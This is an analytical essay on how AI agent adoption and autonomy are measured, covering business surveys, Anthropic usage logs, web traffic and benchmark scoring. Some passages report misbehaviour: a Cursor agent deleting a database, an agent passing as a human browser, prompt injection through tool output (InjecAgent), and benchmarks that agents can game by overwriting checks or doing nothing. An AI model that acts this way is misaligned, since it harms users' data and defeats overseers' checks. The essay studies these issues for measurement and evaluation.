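Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about use "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the share of firms that said yes jumped from about 10% to 17%, although actual use can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks.

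The old wording undercounted AI use because firms use most of their AI outside production. A bakery that bakes by hand but has AI write its advertisements and sort its invoices could truthfully have answered no. In the European Union, about 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that the narrow wording was partly deliberate, as the Bureau had framed the question around production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails.

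If the new figure is right, the old question identified only about 59% of the firms that use AI, and this share varied by industry. Allen (2026) reports in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that the new wording raised measured use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. Professional service firms therefore appeared nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new wording.

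The new figure may still be too low. Economists at the St. Louis Fed predicted that 34% of firms would answer yes to the broader question, twice the actual share, based on the European relationship between production use and any use. They suspect that one general question prompts fewer yes answers than the European survey, which lists eight technologies. The European relationship also may not hold in America.

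Both American wordings included "virtual agents" as an example of AI. In customer service, that phrase has long meant a chatbot, so the word "agent" was in the official questionnaire before most of today's agents existed. A firm with a simple chatbot and a firm whose software settles refunds by itself would both answer yes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), a longer version with extra AI questions, doesn't separate them either. Its questions cover 15 business functions and tasks that AI took over from employees, but not agents.

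The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, after an executive order on the government's name for AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new examples include "virtual SI agents for customer service".

The new, much grander label barely affected the answers. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives figures for all US businesses: 24.6% said yes in the last survey with the old name, and 24.2% and then 25.0% said yes in the next two, which used the new one. Use had been rising by about half a point per survey since August, so the new name may have lowered the share by up to a point. The result may not carry over to "agent", because the Census question defines the new name, while most surveys about agents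 leave the definition to the respondent.

### Six results

The consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey has asked about agents twice. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky et al., 2025) describes agents as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs) that can act in the real world, planning and carrying out several steps. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) adds the word "autonomously" to the definition, and the survey question itself now includes the definition.

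PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, asked American executives about agents in April 2025 and published the results without defining the term. Gartner surveys chief information officers and other technology executives every year. Gartner (2025) describes the sample for the mid-2025 survey, and Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* gives the result. *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) gives the result of the next survey.

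| Survey | Who answered | Definition of an agent | What counts as yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, April 2025 | 308 US executives and directors | None published | Company is adopting agents | 79% |
| Gartner, May–June 2025 | 2,501 technology executives worldwide | None published | Organization has deployed agents | 17% |
| Gartner, 2026 | Technology executives, number not given | None published | Organization has deployed agents | 37% |
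| Singla and colleagues, June–July 2025 | 1,993 people of all ranks in 105 countries | Acts in the real world; plans and carries out several steps | Organization is scaling agents in at least one function | 23% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people of all ranks in 97 countries | The same, but "autonomously" | Organization is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of large organizations, 22% of others |
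| U.S. Census Bureau, November 2025–January 2026 | US businesses, about 20,000 answers per survey | Defines AI only | Business used AI in any function | 18% for AI, no figure for agents |

The three commercial surveys for 2025 were taken within about three months of each other, so real growth can't explain the gap between 17% and 79%.

### Who answers, and which firms count

In May and June 2026, 89% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations regularly used AI, while the Census figure for those weeks was about 21%. The word "agent" appears in the questions as an example at most, so different definitions of it can't explain a fourfold difference. Any survey that overstates AI use this much will probably overstate agent use too.

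Much of the gap arises because the surveys sample different kinds of firms. The Census sample resembles the population of firms, so it consists mostly of small businesses. According to Allen, only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, though those firms employ 56% of the workforce. In Tinkoff and colleagues' sample, 36% of respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. Willison averaged six surveys up to October 2026 and found that 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

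A survey can also count employees instead of firms. In November 2025, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of American executives found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used AI, while the Census data showed that 18% of firms used it. Allen thinks the biggest reason for such gaps is that surveys differ in their samples and in what they count.

The Census Bureau's later figures suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, puts the figure at 18% of firms, or 32% when the same answers are weighted by employment. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Most of the remaining 46 must come from who answered, how the question was asked, or errors in one of the samples.

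Executives plausibly account for part of that gap. They may know about projects that the person filling in a government form has never heard of. But Allen notes that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. People who volunteer for a consulting firm's AI survey are also probably more interested in AI than the average manager.

Gartner (2025) reports that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting AI agents or had already implemented them, far above the 17% of technology executives who had deployed any. In a separate Gartner survey that also counted pilots, the figure was 75% among managers of business software. Much of the gap between the first two figures could therefore come from counting pilots, and the respondent's job seems to matter less than the gap implies.

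A forecaster could combine the two kinds of data to get a rough figure for all American firms. About a quarter of the smaller organizations that use AI in McKinsey's 2026 sample are scaling agents. If the same was true of the 21% of American businesses that used AI at the time, about 5% of all American businesses were scaling agents. The real figure could well be lower, because McKinsey's "smaller" group includes any organization with less than $1 billion in revenue, and some of these are much bigger than a typical American business. Even so, 5% is a better starting point than 79% for a count of firms.

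### Using, piloting and scaling

Survey results can change severalfold depending on how far along a project must be to count, even with the same respondents and the same definition of an agent. In 2025, 62% of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Only 23% said they were scaling them, meaning expanding their use in at least one business function. In any single function, no more than 10% said they were scaling agents.

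IDM's 2026 report, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, has a similar gap between its figures for individual functions and for whole organizations. Its results by function range from 12% in IT and 11% in knowledge management down to 3% in manufacturing. Yet 40% of large organizations and 22% of smaller ones were scaling agents somewhere, or about 29% overall, weighting the two groups by number of respondents.

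A headline that "29% of firms" are scaling agents and one that "at most 12%" are doing so in any given department would both be accurate. An organization counts towards the 29% if it scales agents in any of the eleven functions, and different organizations start in different functions. The results for the eleven functions add up to 84 percentage points, so organizations that scale agents at all do so in roughly three functions on average.

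The share of organizations that report scaling agents in at least one function is more vulnerable to mistaken labels than the share for a single function. Suppose that for each of eleven functions, 2% of organizations without agents wrongly say they are scaling them. If these mistakes were independent, about 20% of organizations without agents would give at least one false yes. One careless respondent probably makes several of the mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the broader figure can still contain many more false positives.

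PwC set a very low threshold for "adopting" agents. Among the 79% of companies that said they were adopting them, 35% were doing so broadly and another 17% had fully adopted them in almost all workflows. This means 41% of all respondents reported more than limited adoption. That is still high compared with McKinsey's survey three months later, in which 23% were scaling agents in at least one part of their business. PwC sells help with agents, and its report urges companies to "get off the bench", so it benefits if readers feel they are falling behind.

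Survey respondents who truthfully report using AI may use it very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms actively use AI and more than two-thirds of executives use it regularly, but the executives' own use averages only 1.5 hours a week.

### What respondents call an agent

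The best evidence that the label itself matters comes from a survey Gartner (2025) conducted in May and June 2025. It covered 360 managers of business software at organizations with at least 250 employees. Seventy-five percent said they were piloting or deploying "some form of AI agents", or had already deployed them. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying "fully autonomous" agents, which Gartner defined as goal-driven tools that need no human oversight.

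The same people answered both questions, so neither firm size nor job title can explain the gap. Project stage can't explain it either, because the smaller figure also includes firms that were only considering agents, which should have made it larger. The gap must come mainly from how respondents understood the two phrases.

Some of the other 60% may have been using agents rather than renamed chatbots, because an agent that asks for approval before consequential steps isn't fully autonomous in Gartner's sense. No more than 75% of these organizations were piloting or using something they considered an agent, and the results don't show how many of those products chose their own steps.

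PwC's description of how companies were using agents came from its work with clients, not from the survey, so it doesn't provide a percentage of basic deployments to subtract from the 79%. PwC reported that many employees were using agent features built into business software for routine tasks such as updating records and answering questions. Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, summarized most deployments as basic uses such as automated data entry and record-keeping.

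Companies may also use agents for basic tasks. A job that a manager calls "data entry" can require an agent if it involves reading a customer's email, finding the right account, noticing a duplicate and correcting both records. PwC's observation is good evidence that agents had changed little about how companies worked in 2025, but weaker evidence that the products weren't agents. PwC says that reports of full adoption often reflect excitement about what agents could do.

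The label can also make surveys miss real agents. About 20% of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said that their organizations were scaling software coding agents, but only 10% reported scaling agents in software engineering when asked about agents by business function. One would expect the two figures to be close, because coding agents are among the clearest examples of agents in use today. Some organizations may use coding agents in their IT departments instead. Other respondents may think of a coding agent as a programming tool and forget it when asked about "AI agents".

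Changes in the label could also explain part of the growth between surveys. Gartner's figure for technology executives rose from 17% to 37% in a year, while McKinsey's rose from 23% to about 29%. An organization's answer to Gartner's survey can change from no to yes just because a vendor adds an "agent" to software the organization already has.

Mislabeling could explain Gartner's whole increase only if it became much more common. Suppose that 90% of organizations with real agents say so in both years, and that 10% of the others wrongly said yes in 2025. If the true share did not change, the correction formula for misclassified counts gives a false-positive rate of about 32% in 2026. That is a large rise for one year, though conceivable in a market where vendors are renaming products. Real use probably grew while the label became looser.

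McKinsey's results are some further evidence that the use of agents really grew. The share of large organizations that were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40%, even though the 2026 definition was slightly stricter, while the share of smaller ones hardly changed. If vendors had simply renamed their assistants, smaller organizations should have reported more agents too. However, large organizations buy different software, which vendors may have renamed first.

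### Agents that managers don't report

Surveys of firms also miss agents that the respondent doesn't know about. An employee can pay for an agent with a personal credit card, or a sales team can build one without telling the IT department. Gartner estimates that 15.3% of technology solutions originate outside central IT, and 80% of technology executives expect AI to expand the number that business departments develop. The number of agents that a chief information officer would leave out of a survey answer may therefore be growing.

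Asking whether a firm uses AI can miss use by its employees, and Census data on AI in general give some idea of how much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that employees use AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms use it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, workers use AI but the firm reports no use. Part of this gap could come from timing, since the question about employees covers six months and the Bureau's main question covers two weeks. The figures also include only employee use that the respondent knew about.

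Hidden use is harder to measure, but comparing firms' answers with workers' answers suggests that it is common. Weighted by employment, 41% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that their employees used AI for work. According to Allen, about 41% of workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI at work. If both figures were right and the firms' respondents knew about all AI use, every employee of the firms that reported AI use would have to use it. It is much more likely that many users work at firms whose respondents said no or didn't know.

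Allen doubts that unreported use is still a major reason surveys disagree, because so many executives now report AI use themselves. This reasoning holds if the executives' figure of 78% is right, since those firms could easily employ all the workers who use AI. If the Census figures are more accurate, a lot of use must be going unreported. The surveys of workers and businesses also cover somewhat different groups, so the comparison is rough. Neither set of data separates agents from chatbots.

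Features built into ordinary software cause survey errors in both directions. One manager may not think of a feature in the accounting program as an agent, even if it pays invoices by itself. Another may report an agent because the vendor uses that word for a feature that only drafts replies. The two hypothetical shops that use the refund product Tansy would both answer wrongly if they went by its label rather than by who makes the payments.

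A better survey would ask what the software did, so that a vendor couldn't change the answers by renaming a product. For example, it could ask whether any program in the business sent a payment, changed a customer's record or published code in the last two weeks without a person approving that action. An old payroll script would also produce a "yes" to that question, so a second could ask whether the program chose the steps itself or followed a fixed sequence. Respondents would still not know about every agent, and direct measures of use, such as providers' logs, are better for finding the ones they miss.

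### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers' statements that AI caused layoffs are also self-reports, and the incentive to exaggerate may be stronger, because investors probably prefer a company that cuts jobs through automation to one that cuts them because sales are falling. The available surveys suggest that AI-related job losses were limited in the year to mid-2026. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports confidential answers that businesses gave the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026, in which 2.0% said AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 95.7% reported no change. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment over three years. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, 14% of respondents at organizations that use AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce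 in the past year, compared with the 32% who had predicted a reduction the year before. Even so, 39% now expect one in the coming year. None of these surveys checked whether the jobs would have disappeared anyway, so even the 14% figure measures what managers believe, or are willing to say, about the cause.

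## Usage logs and web traffic as measures of autonomy

AI companies' servers record what their software does, so the companies can measure the use of agents without surveying managers. Calling a chatbot an agent doesn't change the actions recorded in these logs, so they could in principle replace labels as a measure of autonomy. Few researchers have used them that way. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure how well a system performs rather than how independently people let it work. Using logs avoids relying on the vendor's wording, but someone still has to decide what counts as a human decision or a genuine agent.

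### How Anthropic measured autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A product must have such tools to qualify, however its vendor markets it. But the definition doesn't require the system to choose its own steps, so a scripted workflow that makes one tool call to look up an order would count.

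The study draws on Claude Code sessions and public API traffic. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow sessions from start to finish, but people use it mostly for programming. The public API, through which thousands of other companies build Anthropic's models into their software, covers many more kinds of agent. But Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it analyzed individual tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file.

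Claude rated the API tool calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to follow explicit instructions, and a high score means it seemed to operate independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than for judging a single action, so an 8 doesn't correspond to any level on the scale by Feng and colleagues. Routine checks that a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A high autonomy score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is sophisticated, because an old monitoring script can also run routine checks without supervision.

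### A flat median and a growing tail

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. The rise mentioned earlier, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, was at the 99.9th percentile.

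"AI agents still work for less than a minute at a time" and "AI agents' working time nearly doubles in three months" would both be accurate headlines, the first about the median turn and the second about the longest turns. The median is the better guide to ordinary use. Someone worried about accidents during long unsupervised runs needs to know how long the longest runs last and also how many there are, which a percentile doesn't show. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. If turns per user stayed constant and the share of turns over 45 minutes fell by a third, the number of such turns would still have risen by a third.

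Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports later Claude Code data from companies whose software development Jellyfish tracks. In spring 2026, the median turn lasted one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. These figures can't be added to Anthropic's series to show another doubling, because Jellyfish covers different users and counts idle time. Its formula also can't produce a turn shorter than a minute. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another was only repeating a scheduled check every ten minutes.

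Jellyfish reports low supervision in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. But it defines supervision as the percentage of the turn during which the person was active. Two minutes of activity counts as 50% supervision in a four-minute turn but only 2% in a 94-minute one, so part of the difference between 83% and 9% comes from the definition.

Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts decisions and actions instead of minutes. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed each decision to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with around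 eight when the user kept control of execution and 16 when Claude took control of planning.

These are better measures than elapsed time, since an agent doesn't gain autonomy by waiting for a test to finish. But the June study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person works alongside the agent. It leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity" and where agents probably work most independently. The study's averages therefore likely understate the autonomy of Claude Code as a whole.

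### What counts as human involvement

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's interpretation is that people shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. An incident form that recorded only whether a person had approved the action would miss this kind of oversight.

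Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a gradual accumulation of trust, but some of the rise may reflect which users became experienced. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to let it run from the start. Following the same users over time would help distinguish the two explanations.

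Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. When Anthropic checked the ratings by hand, Claude's ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates messages handles text written by people who aren't directing it, and Claude could count that text as human involvement. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

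The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the transcript. A customer may have an employee check the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. If the refund product Tansy ran on Claude, the logs might show it issuing a refund but not that a clerk had to release the money. The true share of actions with some human check could therefore be above or below 73%.

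Logs can also make messages from software look like messages from a person. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that turns recorded agent sessions into tests, separates messages that people wrote from those that the surrounding software generated but logged under the "user" role. Separating them changes a comparison of Claude Code with OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent.

| Average per session | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
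|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 52.4 | 22.2 |
| Messages logged under the "user" role | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Messages that a person wrote | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Tool calls per "user" message | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Tool calls per message from a person | 9.0 | 6.7 |

OpenClaw prompts itself with reminders and scheduled checks, which are logged as "user" messages. By that logged role, Claude Code does more than three times as much between user messages as OpenClaw, but it does only about a third more when just messages from people are counted. An analyst who relied on the "user" field would therefore badly underestimate OpenClaw's autonomy.

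Even a real person in the loop may decide very little. In a trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to do a statistical analysis. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor on questions with more than one reasonable answer, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Since the assignment was random, the agent can't have been anticipating what each analyst wanted, yet a log would record these choices as human decisions.

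### Counting calls instead of tasks

Sampling by tool call gives long tasks more weight. If one coding task takes 50 tool calls and 25 refunds take two calls each, coding accounts for half of the calls but only one of the 26 tasks. Software engineering made up nearly 50% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample, but that doesn't mean that half of all agents, or half of the tasks people give them, involve software.

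The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions can mislead in the same way, because the share of tasks that include at least one such action may be well above 1%. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a session of 50 tool calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, so the real share of sessions may be lower than that.

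Some of the actions in Anthropic's sample may not have been real. The company can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. The sample also covers only Anthropic's own models, so it leaves out agents running on other companies' models or on open-weight models that people host themselves.

### Could agents do more than users allow?

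Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, a forecaster who inferred capability from usage logs would underestimate it.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Autonomy and success rose together, but this doesn't show that the remaining interventions were unnecessary. Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well.

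Anthropic also contrasts its longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is how long a person would need, while Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. An agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would already be using all the ability METR measured.

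*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) provides stronger evidence, from an experiment that removed the human almost completely. AI agents did research and wrote papers in five runs. A person supplied the access key and opened the terminal, then gave no research advice and was never asked for permission. The agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before completing their first drafts, many times longer than the 99.9th percentile in Claude Code. They also received 19 automated messages, mostly to restart them after they reached usage limits. A log that counted those messages as human input would have hidden the near absence of human involvement, which was the runs' most important feature.

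A finished draft isn't necessarily good research, but the runs show that agents can work alone for far longer than most users let them. Users' expertise may explain part of the gap. In Anthropic's June data, agents took about five actions per instruction from novices and about 12 per instruction from experts. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Agents may use the extra autonomy well only when the user can describe the job precisely.

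The overhang is probably real, but its size is unknown and it is only an average. Some users grant more autonomy than their agent can handle. One company did so with a Cursor agent, which deleted its database in nine seconds. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an agent's capability limits the autonomy people grant it.

### Claude "led" 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes a way to track how much of AI researchers' work AI has automated. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from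 a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Only level 5 involves little or no human participation.

To apply the scale, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company grouped the tasks into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did them, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. No work reached level 5, but more than 90% was at level 3 or above.

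That leaves roughly two-thirds of the work at level 3, just below the threshold for "led". If a slightly more generous evaluator moved a quarter of it up one level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 42%. Epoch AI calls its ratings on this scale "quite subjective", and even someone who watched the work would find it hard to distinguish close direction from supervision. The reported rise since February probably reflects a real change because it is so large, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the evaluator.

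News outlets framed the same estimate differently. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* emphasizes the 26%, while EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) adds that none of the work reached level 5. Both headlines are accurate, but a reader who takes "leads" to mean "works alone" will misunderstand the first.

Besides the employees who supervise their own tasks, Anthropic uses software to monitor its agents. IT之家 reports that in August one system checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most serious go to human reviewers. A task can be described as "under human supervision" even when no person has looked at most of the individual actions in it.

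Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already offers a different kind of check by examining how quickly the company's models were improving. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Still, a measured change in results is better evidence that automation matters than any rating of who led a task.

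### Claude "wrote" 90% of the code

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude accounted for over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. This figure measures who produced the code, not who decided what to build. An engineer might plan a new feature, reject Claude's first two attempts and approve the third, and Claude would still have written nearly every line. The figure is therefore consistent with the June finding that users make most of the planning decisions.

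People dropped this distinction when they repeated earlier figures. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces a viral post to a June report in which Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. The post turned this share of code into a share of employees, saying that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents".

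Press coverage of the June report also gave two different figures. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The September figure suggests rapid growth when compared with the first headline but none when compared with the second. For Claude's share to rise from 80% to 90% while people write the same amount of code, its output has to more than double, from four times theirs to nine times theirs.

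Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged production code, but did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. People still reviewed the code, and The Decoder reports that this review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which may help explain why research didn't speed up by a similar amount.

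### Impostors and hidden agents on the web

Website owners have a different kind of data, records of agents' visits to their sites. Visiting software normally sends a name with each request, but the name can be false. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports November figures from Cequence, which sells protection against malicious bots, and gives examples of bots mistaken for AI agents and AI agents mistaken for humans.

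In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. The traffic came from attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which ordinary scripts can do. In the same period, Cequence counted 281,627 genuine agent visits across five industries.

Adding these together by name would give 695,837 "agent" visits, of which only 40% were genuine. The other 60% or so came from one large attack on a single site. Counting that attack as agent traffic would make agents look dangerous, although 85% of the genuine visits consisted of reading pages or comparing products. Because one attack produced all the false visits, the 40% isn't an estimate of how often visits under agent names are genuine across the web. But a single attacker can more than double a weekly count, and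 agent use would then seem to collapse the following week.

The hidden agent appeared at a large telecom carrier, whose sites began receiving a new kind of automated traffic the day after a big consumer platform released a personal agent in September. In less than a month, this traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed the extra security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. A browser update exposed it, because the traffic switched almost completely to the new version in about 48 hours, while the carrier's customers took about two weeks. One would expect such a fast switch if a single operator managed all the browsers.

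The update is good evidence of automation from one source. Cequence infers from the timing of the launch and the visitors' behavior that an AI agent was choosing the steps, but the update doesn't prove this. If the inference is right, a count of agents by name would have missed more than 270,000 transactions at this carrier and probably attributed them to human customers. Several products in the AI Agent Index also pass as ordinary browsers, so this is probably not the only such case.

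Cequence sells software that classifies visitors by their behavior, so it has a commercial reason to stress that names are unreliable. Pogorelec doesn't explain how the company confirmed which agents were genuine, and the cases come from Cequence's own customers. They are convincing examples, but they can't be used to estimate the sensitivity and specificity needed to correct a count of agent traffic.

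A more reliable count would combine agent providers' records of which sites their software visited with the sites' records of what each visitor did. Matching a random sample of visits across these records would reveal both the impostors and the agents that pass as people, at least for providers willing to take part. Until someone does this, a rise in traffic under agents' names could come from more agents, more impostors or more agents that identify themselves honestly.

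## What benchmarks with agent names measure

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They measure what agents can do under test conditions, whereas usage logs record how much people let agents do. A benchmark normally gives every system the same tasks and the same amount of human help, usually none, so a higher score means that a system completed more tasks. It doesn't show how much supervision the system has in ordinary use. Some benchmarks have "agent" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their names, which makes it easy to mistake a high score for proof that a product works independently.

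The vagueness of "agent" affects benchmarks too. Lassiter and Bent point out that the word can describe a system that calls tools, one that pursues a goal over several steps, or one that adapts over time, and that each requires a different kind of test.

### Four tests and what their scores support

τ-bench tests how an agent deals with customers and tools. InjecAgent tests whether attackers can hijack an agent through text that it reads. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. METR's time horizon has neither "agent" nor "autonomous" in its name, but writers often present it as a measure of autonomy.

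| Test | Task | Help and set-up | Scoring rule | What a score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Handle customers' requests under an airline's rules | Booking tools and a simulated customer | The final database, and sometimes the reply, must match the expected result | "The agent produced the expected result in 35% of these cases" |
| InjecAgent | Use a tool whose response contains an attacker's instruction | Simulated tools; nobody approves actions | Whether the agent follows the attacker | "Attacks of this one kind succeeded in this share of cases" |
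| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goal of small turn-based games | No instructions; the software around the model can vary | Progress through the games, with credit for using few actions | "With this set-up, the model scored 70.3% on these games" |
| METR's time horizon | Complete software, machine learning and security tasks | Tools, but no human help | Mostly automatic checks, with reviewers looking for cheating | "The model should succeed half the time on such tasks if they take a person this long" |

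A shop could not tell from these scores alone whether it can safely let the refund product Tansy pay customers without approval. That also depends on what Tansy does when it fails and how much a wrong payment costs.

### Credit for doing nothing

Even the narrow statements in the last column can be wrong if the scoring is faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure, and it should pass the check only if it has solved the task.

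They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to audit ten popular tests: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven failed the first condition, seven failed the second, and all ten had weaknesses in how their developers reported results.

In τ-bench, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The scoring program checks only that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks. A program that returned empty replies therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored about 35%.

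This makes higher scores hard to interpret too. Suppose an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks. If it passed every impossible request, it completed 22 of every 62 possible ones, or 35%. If it failed every impossible request, it completed 60 of every 62 possible ones, or 97%. Publishing separate scores for the two kinds of request would remove most of this uncertainty.

| Test | Flaw | Possible error, in percentage points |
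|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Doing nothing passes the impossible requests | 38 too high |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the files that check its work | 100 too high |
| KernelBench | The checks vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | 31 too high |
| WebArena | The checks accept some empty or padded answers | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to real websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks | 28 too low |

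The errors for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are the scores a program could get by exploiting the flaw, and an agent that didn't exploit it would gain much less. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more worrying in practice because they come from rechecking work by actual AI systems. KernelBench accepted wrong answers (low specificity), while OSWorld rejected correct ones (low sensitivity), so a forecaster can't correct for bad scoring by lowering every benchmark score.

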